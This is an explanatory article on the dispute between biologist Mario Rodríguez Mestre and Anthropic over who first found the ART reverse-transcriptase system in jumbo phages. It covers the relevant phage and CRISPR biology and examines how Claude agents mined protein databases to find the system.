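# The dispute between biologist Mario Rodríguez Mestre and Anthropic over who found the ART enzyme system

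## Reverse transcriptases, giant phages and DNA repeat arrays

ART is an enzyme system in the genomes of unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. On 23 September 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that agents running on its model, Claude, had discovered it. Four days later The New York Times reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, had studied the same enzymes with colleagues for four years, had not yet published, and had given findings to Claude during that work. According to *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026), a summary of the Times article by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, Mestre asks whether Claude reached the result by its own reasoning or drew partly on his team's work. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' input and that its molecular biologists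 have no access to records of that input.

Part of the disagreement is about what there was to discover, and that takes some biology.

### Phages and jumbo phages

A bacteriophage, or phage, is a virus that infects bacteria. It injects its DNA into a cell and takes over the cell's machinery to make more phages. Most well-studied phages have genomes of a few tens of thousands of DNA letters. Phages with more than 200,000 are conventionally called jumbo phages.

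Jumbo phages stayed obscure partly because researchers commonly separate phages from bacteria with filters whose pores are 100 or 200 nanometres wide, and the biggest particles don't get through. By 2017 biologists had published only 93 isolated phages with genomes longer than 200,000 letters. Metagenomics, which sequences all the DNA in an environmental sample at once, avoids the filter. Jill Banfield's group reported hundreds of huge phages from many environments and hosts, and some of the phages had immune-system genes of a new kind, according to the Innovative Genomics Institute's *huge phages are everywhere*. Even jumbo phages that grow in a laboratory have taken a long time to sequence. Several laboratories had worked on Phage G, the largest phage anyone has cultivated, for more than 50 years before a team led from UNC Charlotte resolved its entire genome.

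A genome that large can hold many genes beyond those a phage needs to copy itself. Nobody knows what most of these extra genes do, so a strange gene in a jumbo phage is not surprising in itself.

### What reverse transcriptases do

Cells normally copy DNA into RNA and then read the RNA to build proteins. A reverse transcriptase (RT) reverses the first step, building DNA from an RNA template. David Baltimore and Howard Temin discovered RTs in retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and biologists have since found dozens more RT families across all domains of life. *Antiviral reverse transcriptases reveal the evolutionary origin of telomerase* (Tang, Ramirez et al., 2025), which Mestre co-authored, says that RTs probably began in mobile genetic elements, stretches of DNA that move or copy themselves around a genome. Cells then put some RTs to other uses. In human cells, one is part of telomerase,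 which extends the ends of chromosomes.

Most of the repurposed RTs studied in bacteria defend the cell against phages. Retrons, for example, consist of an RT, a non-coding RNA (one that functions without being translated into protein) and a toxic protein. The RT copies part of the RNA into DNA, and the resulting complex keeps the toxin inactive. When an infecting phage disturbs the complex, the freed toxin kills the cell before the phage can spread to neighbouring cells.

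*New retron systems from environmental bacteria identify triggers of anti-phage defense* (Nakamura, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), another paper Mestre co-authored, identified the disturbance that triggers two retrons from environmental bacteria. The team sequenced eight mutant phages that had escaped the defence. All eight had a mutation in the same gene, which encodes an enzyme that attaches chemical tags to DNA. When the team put three of those mutations into otherwise normal phages, the retrons no longer stopped them.

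Defence-associated reverse transcriptases (DRTs) are the other example. They became a recognised category in 2020, when Gao and colleagues moved several unstudied bacterial reverse transcriptases into *E. coli* and found that they made the bacteria resistant to phages. That survey defined nine types, DRT1 to DRT9. Many immune systems destroy the invader's DNA, but DRTs make new DNA. The DRT2 enzyme repeatedly copies a looped non-coding RNA to assemble a gene that did not exist in the cell before, which encodes a protein toxic to the cell. DRT9 produces long strings of a single DNA letter, A. Tong (2026), in *Defense-associated reverse transcriptases define an emerging class of noncanonical DNA-writing systems*, still lists three of the nine types, DRT1, DRT5 and DRT8, as having no established mechanism. Biologists can therefore be quite sure that a system stops phages without knowing how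 it does so.

It is less clear why a phage would carry an RT. The RT might be for defence, since a phage that has settled into a bacterium's genome benefits from keeping rival phages out, and some phages do carry defence genes. RTs also work in diversity-generating retroelements, where they make error-filled copies of a short sequence that replace part of a gene. In the phage where biologists first found such an element, that gene encodes the protein that grips the host, so some of the phage's descendants can infect bacteria that the parent could not. An RT in a jumbo phage might do either of these things, or something nobody has seen yet.

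RTs also have commercial value. Laboratories routinely use them to copy RNA into DNA for analysis, and engineers have adapted retrons to make DNA templates for genome editing inside living cells.

### Repeat arrays and how CRISPR works

The "CRISPR-like repeats" in the title of Anthropic's announcement are a repeat array, meaning similar DNA units placed one after another. CRISPR is the best-known repeat array.

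The first CRISPR array described, in *E. coli*, had a 29-letter sequence that recurred unchanged, with 32 letters of varying sequence between copies, according to the review *Bacterial CRISPR Regions*. Biologists call the constant parts repeats and the variable parts spacers. Many spacers match phage DNA because the bacterium has kept fragments from earlier infections.

The array does its work through RNA:

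- The cell copies the array into a long RNA and cuts this into short RNAs, each carrying the sequence of one spacer.
- A short RNA joins a Cas (CRISPR-associated) protein, whose gene usually lies close to the array.
- If DNA matching the spacer enters the cell, the RNA pairs with it letter by letter, and the protein cuts it.

The RNA determines the target, so the same protein can attack many different phages. This also makes the system useful to engineers, who can change where the protein cuts by supplying a new RNA.

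So when a biologist sees an array beside an enzyme gene, as in ART, an obvious guess is that the array encodes a set of RNAs for the enzyme to use. This is only a guess, because genomes contain many kinds of repeats and most have nothing to do with guiding proteins.

### How genome mining works

Genome mining is the search of sequence databases for unknown genes and molecular systems. It usually starts with a protein that biologists already understand. Software finds the protein's relatives by similar sequence or, for very distant relatives, by similar predicted shape. Researchers then sort the hits into groups, usually by building an evolutionary tree, and look for groups that differ from any described in the literature.

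Next they look at the neighbouring genes, because bacteria and phages tend to keep genes that work together side by side. A gene next to the RT in one genome could be there by chance, but if it is there in hundreds of distantly related genomes, it probably works with the RT. Non-coding RNAs are harder to spot because they have no protein sequence. One sign is a stretch of DNA between genes that stays similar across species, or that changes in matched pairs of letters so that the RNA still folds into the same shape.

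All of this gives a hypothesis, which then has to be tested in the laboratory. Researchers often move the candidate genes into a standard strain of *E. coli* instead of deleting them from their original host, because the host may well have several other defences that could hide the effect of losing one.

The work of Tang and colleagues on a tenth type, DRT10, shows the whole sequence of steps. They chose a group of RTs known as UG17 because its genes often lie in "defence islands", regions where bacteria keep many immune genes together. They kept finding the RT gene next to a gene for a protein with a SLATT domain. They put three versions of the system into a laboratory strain, and all three protected it against a range of phages. Deleting the SLATT gene or disabling the RT ended the protection. Two of the three systems also had a recombinase gene nearby, but deleting it made no difference,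 which shows that a gene near the RT is not necessarily part of the defence. To find the RNA, the team pulled the RT out of cells with the RNA bound to it. They found a non-coding RNA of 137 letters, and the defence also failed without it.

Examining search results is the slow part when databases are this large. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* is the preprint (a paper made public before peer review) behind Anthropic's announcement. In it, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out that software sorts its hits by features somebody chose in advance, so it misses anomalies outside those features. This is why even systematic surveys end with an expert reading through the results, but experts can't read through billions of proteins.

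### From a pattern to a tool

"Discovery" can refer to several different achievements in this kind of work. The discovery of CRISPR had four stages, which are easy to tell apart because they were spread over a long time.

1. Noticing a pattern. Yoshizumi Ishino and colleagues came across the repeats in *E. coli* in 1987 while studying a nearby gene. Francisco Mojica, then a PhD student in Spain, saw similar repeats in a salt-loving microbe and reported them in 1993. Mojica searched the older literature by hand and found the Japanese paper, as *The CRISPR-Cas System and Clinical Applications of CRISPR-Based Gene Editing in Hematology* recounts. Nobody knew what the repeats were for.
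2. Showing that it is a real and conserved system. In 2000 Mojica and colleagues surveyed many microbes and proposed that the repeats formed a single family. In 2002 Ruud Jansen and colleagues identified the *cas* genes beside the arrays, which suggested that the two worked together. The name CRISPR dates from the same year.
3. Finding its function. In 2005 three research groups linked CRISPR to immunity, on the evidence that spacers matched phage DNA, according to *Advances in CRISPR/Cas9*. The first experimental proof came in 2007, from work on *Streptococcus* bacteria.
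4. Making a tool. In 2012 Emmanuelle Charpentier, Jennifer Doudna and their colleagues showed that they could merge two of the system's natural RNAs into a single guide and use it to direct cuts at chosen places in DNA.

The stages spanned 25 years, and different people led at different times. *Perspectives of RNAi, CUADb and CRISPR/Cas as Innovative Antisense Technologies* calls it difficult to attribute the discovery to any one person or team. Charpentier and Doudna won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for a narrower achievement, which the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *A Tool for Genome Editing* (2020) describes as "the development of a method for genome editing". The award came 33 years after Ishino reported the repeats.

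The difference between the first two stages is easy to underestimate. One odd stretch of DNA may be an accident of one genome or an error in assembling the sequence. Showing that the same parts occur together in many genomes requires a survey, which computers have made much faster than it was for Mojica. Researchers still mostly need experiments to determine function. ART's function is unknown, as Anthropic said when it announced the find.

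### TIGR-Tas, a recent case led by people

A system published in February 2025 is a closer comparison for ART than CRISPR is, because it came from modern genome mining and is found mostly in phages. Feng Zhang's group at MIT and the Broad Institute, which had earlier helped turn CRISPR into an editing tool, was searching for new RNA-guided proteins. The McGovern Institute's *An ancient RNA-guided system could simplify delivery of gene editing therapies* (2025) describes the search.

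The team started with the part of Cas9, the best-known Cas protein, that holds the guide RNA. They searched hundreds of millions of proteins with known or predicted structures for a similar part. They found IS110, a protein that other researchers had already shown to bind RNA, and repeated the search with the relevant part of IS110. The hits were then so diverse that the usual evolutionary trees, which depend on similar sequences, were of little use. The team grouped them with a protein language model, an AI system that learns from protein sequences much as a chatbot's model learns from text.

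One distinct group of proteins had genes next to regularly spaced repeats that resembled a CRISPR array. The team named the arrays TIGR, for Tandem Interspaced Guide RNA, and the proteins Tas, for TIGR-associated. They found more than 20,000 Tas proteins. The guess that the arrays encode RNA guides was right in this case, and some Tas proteins cut the DNA to which the guides lead them. The team experimented with dozens of the proteins and could program some of them to cut chosen sites in human cells. Tas proteins are on average a quarter of the size of Cas9, which should make them easier to deliver in a therapy. They also don't need the short marker sequence that CRISPR proteins require next to a target.

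People chose what to look for at each step of this search, and AI sorted the results. The research also proceeded in a different order from the work on CRISPR. Zhang's group got TIGR proteins to cut DNA in human cells while it was still investigating what TIGR systems do for the phages that carry them.

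## Research on these enzymes before September 2026

For years before Anthropic announced ART, Mestre had specialised in using computers to find bacterial reverse transcriptases. His two main surveys of them are public, but he has not published his work on the jumbo-phage enzymes, so information about its contents and dates comes from what he has told reporters.

### Mestre's published surveys

The first survey, published in Nucleic Acids Research in 2020 with Mestre as first author, covered retrons. At the time, biologists thought of a retron as an RT plus a non-coding RNA. About a third of known retrons also carried another gene, and nobody knew what it did.

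Mestre and colleagues took a large existing collection of RT sequences from bacteria and archaea and wrote software to find genes that occur specifically with retron RTs. They found that retrons generally have a third component, either a separate protein or an extra domain fused to the RT, and used this component to divide retrons into 13 types. In the same year, other groups showed in the laboratory that retrons are defences, and the third component often turned out to be the toxin.

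The second survey, *UG/Abi* by Mestre, Gao and colleagues, appeared in the same journal in 2022, though the library of Universiti Teknologi Malaysia catalogues it under 2023. "UG" stands for "unknown groups", RTs that earlier classifications had set apart without knowing what they did. "Abi" stands for abortive infection, a defence in which an infected cell dies or stops growing before the phage can spread. The RTs in some abortive-infection systems are closely related to the unknown groups.

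The team analysed both together and identified 42 groups. Most seemed to work with other genes or extra protein domains, and the team used these associations to sort the systems into three classes. Most groups were also linked to defence or mobile genetic elements. In laboratory tests, four groups protected bacteria from phages, though biologists had not previously connected them with defence. The team also found one of the systems in newly described families of human gut viruses.

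The paper's ten authors include Linyi Alex Gao, who led the 2020 work that established DRTs as a category, and Feng Zhang, whose group later found TIGR-Tas. Their co-authorship is not evidence that either knew about Mestre's later work on jumbo phages.

By 2022, Mestre had a method for finding the partner genes of RTs and had seen an RT system in phage genomes. This makes it quite believable that he would come across the jumbo-phage enzymes early. It is weaker evidence that he noticed the repeats, because both surveys looked for genes and protein domains that accompany the RT, and ART's array is non-coding DNA. Such a search could find ART's partner gene and miss the array.

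Mestre later moved to the University of Copenhagen for a doctorate. In December 2025, his Bluesky profile still described him as "PhDoing" there and listed his interests as mobile genetic elements, CRISPR and defence systems. The two 2025 papers he co-authored, on DRT10 and on the triggers of retrons, belong to the same line of research. Both concern bacterial defences against phages, whereas ART is in the phages' own genomes.

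### The unpublished work on "jumbotrons"

Mestre first came across the enzymes in jumbo phages in 2022, according to the New York Times story as retold in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026). His team nicknamed the enzymes "jumbotrons" and was still working on them in September 2026. The "four years" in the press coverage refers to this period.

He gave the Times a much looser date for the repeats, saying "we were aware of these repeats more than one year ago." The story ran on 27 September 2026, so the date he gave is September 2025 at the latest and possibly much earlier.

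The date for the repeats matters more than the date for the enzymes, because Anthropic does not claim that Claude discovered the RT, only that Claude appears to be the first to have noticed the array and the partner protein. Having known the enzymes since 2022 would not challenge that claim if a team had never looked at the DNA beside them. A team that knew about the repeats by September 2025 would challenge it, and would also have been months ahead of Anthropic's biologists, since the company formed its research group in the spring of 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026).

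In the Spanish newspaper elDiario.es, Martínez Ron (2026), *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le ha robado sus*, reports Mestre as maintaining that he described the system in 2022 ("fue descrito por él en 2022"), without giving separate dates for the enzymes and the repeats. This is the newspaper's summary, not a quotation. In biology, "describing" a system usually means publishing an account of it, but according to the Times, the team had published nothing on these enzymes. The phrase could refer to a private description, or could loosely mean that he first came across the enzymes that year. He may also have known of the repeats in 2022 and been cautious with the Times. Without a dated document, the safer reading is the one closest to his quoted words, that he came across the enzymes in 2022 and the repeats at some point before late September 2025.

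How much of ART his team had found is also unclear. ART consists of an RT, a partner gene and an array. Mestre told CNN, "It is essentially the same finding," according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). But the reported dates cover only the enzymes and the repeats. Neither Bot Mutiny nor Recul reports when the team noticed the partner gene, how many phages it found the combination in, or whether it had studied the combination in laboratory experiments.

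These details would show whether the team had only seen repeats beside one RT or had surveyed enough phages to establish a system. Mestre's 2020 and 2022 papers are surveys of that kind, so he knew how to do one.

Rodríguez Mestre says the material exists in some written form. Recul mentions drafts of his dissertation and analyses of the systems, which he kept on a private Claude account. It adds that outsiders cannot yet compare his evidence with Anthropic's.

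### What other researchers knew

Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that part of ART was already known. It wrote that the RT, found in a jumbo phage, "had been identified in previous studies" (quoted in Manney, 2026, *An AI Went Looking Through DNA and Found Something Humans Had Missed*). The quoted passage does not name those studies or make clear whether they include Mestre's 2022 survey.

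An "identified" RT may only have been listed in a survey. People who compile surveys of RTs look closely at only a few of the sequences, so an RT can be listed in a published catalogue for years before anyone examines the DNA around it. This also explains how Yoon and colleagues can call ART a "novel family of jumbo-phage RTs" in their preprint while Anthropic concedes in its announcement that the RT was known. They present the combination of the family, its array and its partner gene as new.

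The idea of looking for such companions was not new either. Yoon and colleagues start by observing that bacterial RTs often work with a partner protein and non-coding RNAs encoded at the same locus, a pattern Mestre's 2020 survey had documented for retrons.

"Many of us know about these systems," Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes and the University of California, San Francisco, told the Times, as Bot Mutiny reports. His laboratory develops retrons as genome-editing tools, so he is well placed to know what RT researchers discuss among themselves. If he meant RTs with repeat arrays in jumbo phages, then several people had noticed the array before Claude did, which goes further than Anthropic's concession. But he could also have meant jumbo-phage RTs in general, in which case Anthropic had already conceded the point. The published remark is too short to show which he meant,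 and it gives no date.

Anthropic's later statement is easier to defend than its announcement. The announcement suggested that Claude was the first to notice the array and the partner protein, which would be wrong if anyone had noticed them earlier, even without publishing. After Mestre spoke out, the company said it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". That statement covers only published work, so Mestre and Shipman could both be right without contradicting it, but it leaves open whether unpublished knowledge should count toward scientific priority.

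The other earlier work was reportedly done at Stanford. Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, acknowledged that a team there had earlier found a system "in some ways similar to the one Claude found". Bot Mutiny does not name the system, cite a publication or list the system's parts, so it cannot be compared with ART component by component.

The result of such a comparison would depend mostly on whether the Stanford system has an array:

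- If it has an RT and a partner gene but no array, it resembles ART only in the way that many retrons and DRTs do, and Anthropic's claim is unaffected.
- If it has an array beside some other kind of enzyme, it is more like CRISPR or TIGR-Tas. ART would still be new as an RT system.
- If it has an RT with an array of long repeats, the basic layout was already known, and ART would be a second example of it or a relative.

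Anthropic's announcement is compatible with any of these. In the passage Manney quotes, the company wrote that ART's characteristics had been found together in only "a handful of other systems".

Mestre's position would be stronger if his team had mentioned the repeats in public, even informally, in a conference talk, a poster, a deposited thesis or a note on a database entry. Neither Recul nor Bot Mutiny reports any such mention, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because talks and posters often leave no trace online. Claude found the array in sequences already stored in databases, so other researchers may well have had the repeats on file without a label identifying them.

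The table lists these items by date. Every entry about what researchers knew before publication relies on someone's account rather than independent documentation.

| Date | What was known | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Retrons generally have a third component; 13 types | Public | Mestre's first survey |
| 2022 | 42 groups of UG/Abi RTs, many with partner genes; one system present in gut viruses | Public | Mestre and colleagues |
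| 2022 | The enzymes in jumbo phages, later nicknamed "jumbotrons" | Private | Mestre's word, via Bot Mutiny |
| 2022 | The system as a whole, "described" by Mestre | Asserted; no publication identified | Newspaper's summary of his position, in Martínez Ron |
| September 2025 at the latest | The repeats beside the enzymes | Private | Mestre's word, via Bot Mutiny |
| Before September 2026, no date given | The jumbo-phage RT, without its array or partner gene | Public, in studies not named | Anthropic's word, quoted by Manney |
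| Before September 2026, no date given | A Stanford system similar "in some ways" | Asserted; parts not specified | Amodei's word, via Bot Mutiny |
| No date given | "These systems", known to "many of us" | Asserted; meaning unclear | Shipman's word, via Bot Mutiny |
| 23 September 2026 | RT, partner gene and repeat array as one system | Public | Anthropic |

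## How Claude agents searched the database and what they found

Anthropic found ART while testing whether AI agents could do genome mining by themselves. Yoon and colleagues, six researchers at the company, also wanted to know whether a model that reads the sequences would detect oddities in features that ordinary search software doesn't sort by. All the figures for the search come from Anthropic.

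### The brief and the agents

The team chose RTs as its test case. Bacterial RTs often have a partner gene and non-coding RNAs beside them, so an agent would have a known pattern to look for. The databases are also doubling in size about every four years, according to Yoon and colleagues.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the team gave Claude one research brief, to find new RT systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. Each cluster is a group of similar protein sequences, so a search doesn't have to examine near-duplicates one by one. Agents running the model Claude Mythos 5 did the rest of the work. They ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for letting Claude write and run programs. The team put Claude Code inside a "harness", software that lets a model work through a long task with little supervision.

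For each task, one agent planned and carried out the work, and another agent using the same model reviewed it. Such a reviewer can catch a bug in a script or a conclusion that the data don't support, but it is less likely to catch a mistake that the model makes consistently.

Agents could also open new tasks as they worked, so one that found something strange could follow it up.

The prompt asked for new RTs that deserved attention, according to 张 (2026) in *AI智能体自主发现未知酶系统*, a report in the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The agents therefore had to find new RTs and judge which ones were interesting. Neither Constantin nor 张 mentions any instruction to look at jumbo phages or repeats.

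Anthropic wrote that Claude made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". This seems a fair description of the search as Constantin reports it, but people had already made some important choices when they picked the enzyme family and the database and built the harness. Anthropic also says that a single team does everything from training Claude in biology to running laboratory experiments, so although the agents worked unattended, biologists at the company had helped train the model they used.

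### From 1.9 billion clusters to 19 reports

The campaign ran for 21.5 hours without human input. The figures Constantin reports from the preprint differ slightly from those 张 reports from Anthropic's blog post.

| | Preprint, in Constantin | Blog post, in 张 |
|---|---|---|
| Protein clusters searched | 1.9 billion | Not given |
| RTs recovered | About 200,000 clusters | Nearly 200,000 enzymes |
| Candidates | 3,564 partner families | About 3,500 systems |
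| Final selection | 19 reports | 20 candidates |
| Agents | 949 sessions | About 950 agents |
| Tokens | 215.6 million | About 210 million |
| Running time | 21.5 hours | 21 hours |

Most of the differences look like rounding. The change from 19 to 20 may be rounding too, or one report may have covered two candidates.

The change in what is being counted is more misleading. The preprint lists 3,564 candidate partner families, which are groups of related genes that might work with an RT. The blog post calls them candidate systems, and this version spread. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), a story from the Anadolu news agency, says the agents identified 3,500 candidate RT systems, which sounds as if Claude had found thousands of possible new enzyme systems. The number of real systems among the 3,564 families could be much smaller, because a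 gene can sit near an RT by accident and a single system can have more than one partner gene.

It also means that the search wasn't a single sieve. The steps were roughly these:

1. The agents searched the 1.9 billion protein clusters for RTs and recovered about 200,000 clusters, or one in every 9,500.
2. They looked at genes near the RTs and scored 3,564 families of them as possible partners. This step counts neighbouring genes, so the 3,564 are not a subset of the 200,000.
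3. They wrote 19 reports for people to review, which is one for every 188 partner families scored.

Scores for partner genes usually depend on how specific the association is. If one gene family appears beside RTs in 90 of the 100 places where it occurs, and another in 90 of 50,000, only the first is a good candidate. Mestre's 2020 survey of retrons used the same principle.

The 215.6 million tokens average about 227,000 per session, about as much text as a long novel. A token is a chunk of text, usually a few characters long, that a language model reads or writes.

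Zhang's description of about 950 agents working in parallel for 21 hours is probably misleading. If 949 agents had all run for the whole period, each would have handled only about three tokens per second, which is very slow for a language model, even allowing for time spent waiting for programs to finish. Constantin's account, in which agents kept opening new tasks, fits better with many short sessions that started at different times, one every 82 seconds on average.

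The token count also limits how much DNA the agents could have read. Divided among 200,000 RT clusters, 215.6 million tokens is about 1,080 tokens per cluster. If a token holds three letters of DNA, that would cover about 3,200 letters, enough for the RT gene and a little of the DNA around it, but would leave no tokens for writing code, reasoning or reviewing. So if the total includes what the agents read as well as what they wrote, they can't have read the raw DNA around more than a small fraction of the RTs. In that case, programs must have done most of the sorting, and the agents read sequences directly only in selected places.

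An agent found ART by reading DNA directly, but the agents could do this for only some loci, so they may have missed other arrays in the same database. One campaign also isn't enough to tell how reliably the method works. Agents given the same brief again might open different tasks and miss ART. Estimating the success rate would require repeated runs and knowing how many of the other 18 reports described something real and new.

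### How an agent noticed the repeats

Yoon and colleagues list ART among the top candidates, but it did not come from the scoring of partner genes. Constantin reports that an agent found it during a side investigation, when it was reading the raw DNA next to an unusual RT and noticed repeats "by eye". The agent counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the scientific literature before reporting the find.

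"By eye" is a figure of speech, since the model received the DNA as text. It probably means that the agent recognised the repeats from the letters before it ran any program to look for them.

Counting them afterwards was a sensible check, because language models can make mistakes about long strings of letters. An apparent pattern is weak evidence until the length of the units and how regularly they occur are measured.

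The comparison with known systems was necessary because RTs near repeated DNA were already known. Some CRISPR systems include an RT, which lets bacteria store fragments of RNA as well as DNA in the array. Diversity-generating retroelements also have an RT, along with at least two similar stretches of DNA, namely the template and the part of the gene that the error-filled copy replaces. An agent that stopped after finding an RT beside repeats could easily have rediscovered one of these systems.

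The literature search was a limited check on novelty because it could find papers that described the array but not unpublished findings. Mestre says his team had such findings.

In one sense, ART's array was not hard to notice. Programs for finding tandem repeats have existed for decades, and one of them could probably have flagged the array if somebody had run it on the right stretch of DNA. Programs designed for CRISPR would be less likely to flag it, because they look for much shorter repeats. Biologists also often view a locus as a diagram with arrows for the genes, in which an array of non-coding DNA is just a gap between two arrows, so a researcher could look at the diagram many times without seeing anything odd.

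The agent's contribution was mainly to look at the sequence itself and decide that the repeats were worth pursuing. The team had hoped to test whether a model could notice something nobody had told it to look for. An ordinary pipeline can score partner genes, so agents that do this faster are useful but don't demonstrate that ability. ART is some evidence that a model has it, although this is a single case and the agent already had reason to think the RT was unusual.

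### Signals inside the model

Yoon and colleagues also used interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model as it produces its output, to look for an explanation of how Mythos 5 recognized the repeats. They attribute the recognition to "specific Mythos 5 internal signals that respond to repeated DNA".

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers and transforms the list many times before predicting the next token. Researchers can search these numbers for patterns that appear when the model processes a particular kind of content, such as a programming language, a person's name or, here, repeated DNA. They can then check whether a pattern was present when the model did something of interest.

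Mythos 5 very likely has signals for repetition, because language models learn to predict the next token and repetition makes prediction much easier. Once a model has read one 200-letter unit of an array and the start of another, its best guess is that the rest of the second unit will resemble the first. Tracking repeats therefore improves its predictions on DNA as well as on ordinary text. ART's units produce distinct RNAs, so they are not exact copies, and the model would have had to recognise an approximate match.

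The word "attributable" is a claim about causes, and it needs stronger evidence than a signal that was active at the right time. Two kinds of control are important for a claim like this:

- Researchers can change the input. If they shuffle the DNA so that it has the same letters but no repeats, the signal should disappear. Repeated English text would show whether the signal is about DNA or about repetition in general.
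- Researchers can change the model. If they suppress the signal while the model reads the array, the model should stop noticing the repeats. Suppressing other signals of similar strength should make no difference, as otherwise the researchers may simply have damaged the model.

Only the second kind tests whether the signal causes the behaviour. With the first kind alone, some other process could be causing the behaviour and producing the signal as a by-product.

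Even strong evidence of both kinds would explain only part of what the agent did. Genomes are full of repeats, so a model that flagged every one would be of little use to a biologist. The agent also judged that these repeats, beside this enzyme, were unlike anything in the systems it knew. A signal for repeated DNA doesn't explain that judgement or why an agent was reading this locus. It also can't show whether Mestre's data played any role, because the signal should respond to repeated DNA whether or not the model had encountered a description of ART before.

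### What people did afterwards

The unattended search ended with the 19 reports, which people then reviewed. The authors directed the later analysis of ART. According to 张, Anthropic said that the AI only searched the data, screened candidates and organised hypotheses, while human scientists did the laboratory work.

An agent noticed the repeats at one locus and checked them against known systems, and people carried out the laboratory tests. It is less clear who surveyed the related RTs. The agent counted the repeats beside one RT, but the preprint describes a whole family of RTs whose arrays vary in length, which requires a survey of many phages. In the history of CRISPR, noticing a pattern and showing that it was a real, conserved system were separate achievements. Yoon and colleagues credit Claude with identifying the ART family, which suggests that agents did at least some of the survey,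 but Constantin's account of the unattended run mentions only the counting, the comparison and the literature search.

According to 张, Anthropic says that this kind of genome mining, if it can be scaled up, could reduce weeks or months of expert analysis to hours. The agents' 21.5 hours cover the search and the writing of reports, but not the time people spent setting up the search, reviewing the reports and testing ART in the laboratory. The "weeks or months" for an expert may well include some of that work, so the comparison probably overstates the agents' advantage somewhat, though they still saved a lot of time on the part of the work they did.

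### What ART consists of

Nobody knows what ART's partner gene does. The array beside it consists of units about 200 letters long. Constantin gives a range of 3 to 21 copies, so the arrays should be about 600 to 4,200 letters long. CRISPR's units are much smaller. In the *E. coli* array that Ishino found, a repeat and a spacer together take up 61 letters.

None of the ART arrays has *cas* genes nearby. This is good evidence that ART isn't one of the CRISPR systems that include an RT, because CRISPR systems need Cas proteins to work.

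Two pieces of evidence suggest that the array does something. First, scientists in Anthropic's laboratory found that it produces a set of distinct short RNAs. An array that was only leftover DNA might have produced no RNA.

The second comes from data that were already public, on the RNA in bacteria infected with a *Staphylococcus* phage. Constantin reports that fifteen minutes after infection, RNAs from the array made up as much as 8% of all the phage's RNA. Even the longest array would be only about 2% of the DNA in a phage with 200,000 letters, the minimum for a jumbo phage. Its RNAs would then be almost four times as abundant as its length alone would predict, and the excess would be greater for a shorter array or a larger genome. This comparison is crude, since phages use some genes much more heavily than others and 8% is the highest figure. But an array that produces this much of a phage's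 RNA probably benefits the phage.

The RNAs also appeared as separate units. Either the infected cell makes one long RNA that is then cut up, as happens in CRISPR, or each unit has its own signal for starting an RNA. Yoon and colleagues think the pattern suggests an RT system "directed by a repertoire of distinct RNAs".

The *Staphylococcus* data also matter to the dispute because they show that abundant traces of ART were available to anyone who analysed that dataset. Other researchers could have come across the RNAs without knowing about the RT.

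### What nobody has shown yet

Constantin reports that, in the preprint, the team acknowledges it has not shown that the RT is active or that the RT works on the RNAs from the array.

The first gap exists even though the "RT" in ART's name stands for reverse transcriptase. Biologists usually identify an RT by its sequence, which shows that it belongs to the family but not that it still makes DNA, because enzymes can lose their original activity and take on another role. To test whether this one makes DNA, researchers could supply the purified enzyme with RNA and the building blocks of DNA and look for new DNA. They could also disable the part of the enzyme that does the copying and see what changes in an infected cell.

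The link between the RT and the RNAs is based on their position in the genome, but neighbouring genes don't always work together, as the recombinase gene near DRT10 showed. Pulling the enzyme out of cells along with any attached RNA, as Tang and colleagues did for DRT10, would show whether it binds the array's RNAs.

If it does, it is still unclear what the RNAs are for. Their resemblance to CRISPR suggests that they are guides, which would lead the enzyme to matching DNA or RNA. But they could instead be templates that the enzyme copies into DNA, as happens with the RTs in retrons and DRT2. An array of 21 different units could then let the phage make 21 different pieces of DNA during infection. The RNAs may also do both jobs, or help the enzyme in some other way. The difference matters to engineers, who could redirect the enzyme by changing a guide, or choose what DNA it makes by changing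 a template.

Anthropic argues by analogy that ART is important. The known systems with the same combination of features are all programmable and can cut, copy or paste DNA, so ART may share these abilities. The analogy is a good reason to study ART but fairly weak evidence of what it does, since only a handful of such systems are known and no published result shows ART changing DNA. 张 similarly says the resemblance justifies investigating ART as an RNA-guided enzyme but doesn't establish that it can edit genes.

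Nobody knows what ART does for the phage. Besides the possibilities that apply to any phage RT, it might help the phage overcome its host's defences. Deleting the RT, the partner gene and the array one at a time would show whether the phage needs each of them, and under what conditions. Anthropic's page about the discovery, last modified on 28 October 2026, still describes the system's function as unknown in its summary.

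## Anthropic's announcement and the objection that noticing a pattern is not a discovery

The public learned of Anthropic's biology laboratory on 18 September 2026, five days before it learned of ART, when Reuters reported that the company had built a wet lab (a laboratory for physical experiments) in the San Francisco Bay Area. The research group had existed since the spring, which is why headlines such as Geo News' *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug programme* (2026) used the word "quietly".

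According to 李's *Anthropic悄悄建起生物实验室*, a summary on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Reuters learned of Anthropic's biology lab from two people familiar with the matter. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, confirmed the report and said that real laboratory work was still the final test in biology and that some things go much faster when a company does them itself.

The purpose of the lab was still unclear. Anthropic had started a drug programme in June for diseases that the pharmaceutical industry neglects, but *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that a spokesperson told Reuters the lab was "not for drug discovery specifically". It also describes a plan for robots run by Claude to automate some of the experiments.

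Anthropic had commercial reasons to want an impressive first result. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, it had bought the start-up Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock, and life sciences had become one of its largest investments of staff and money, according to 李. These are reasons to read Anthropic's description of the result carefully, though they don't make the result wrong.

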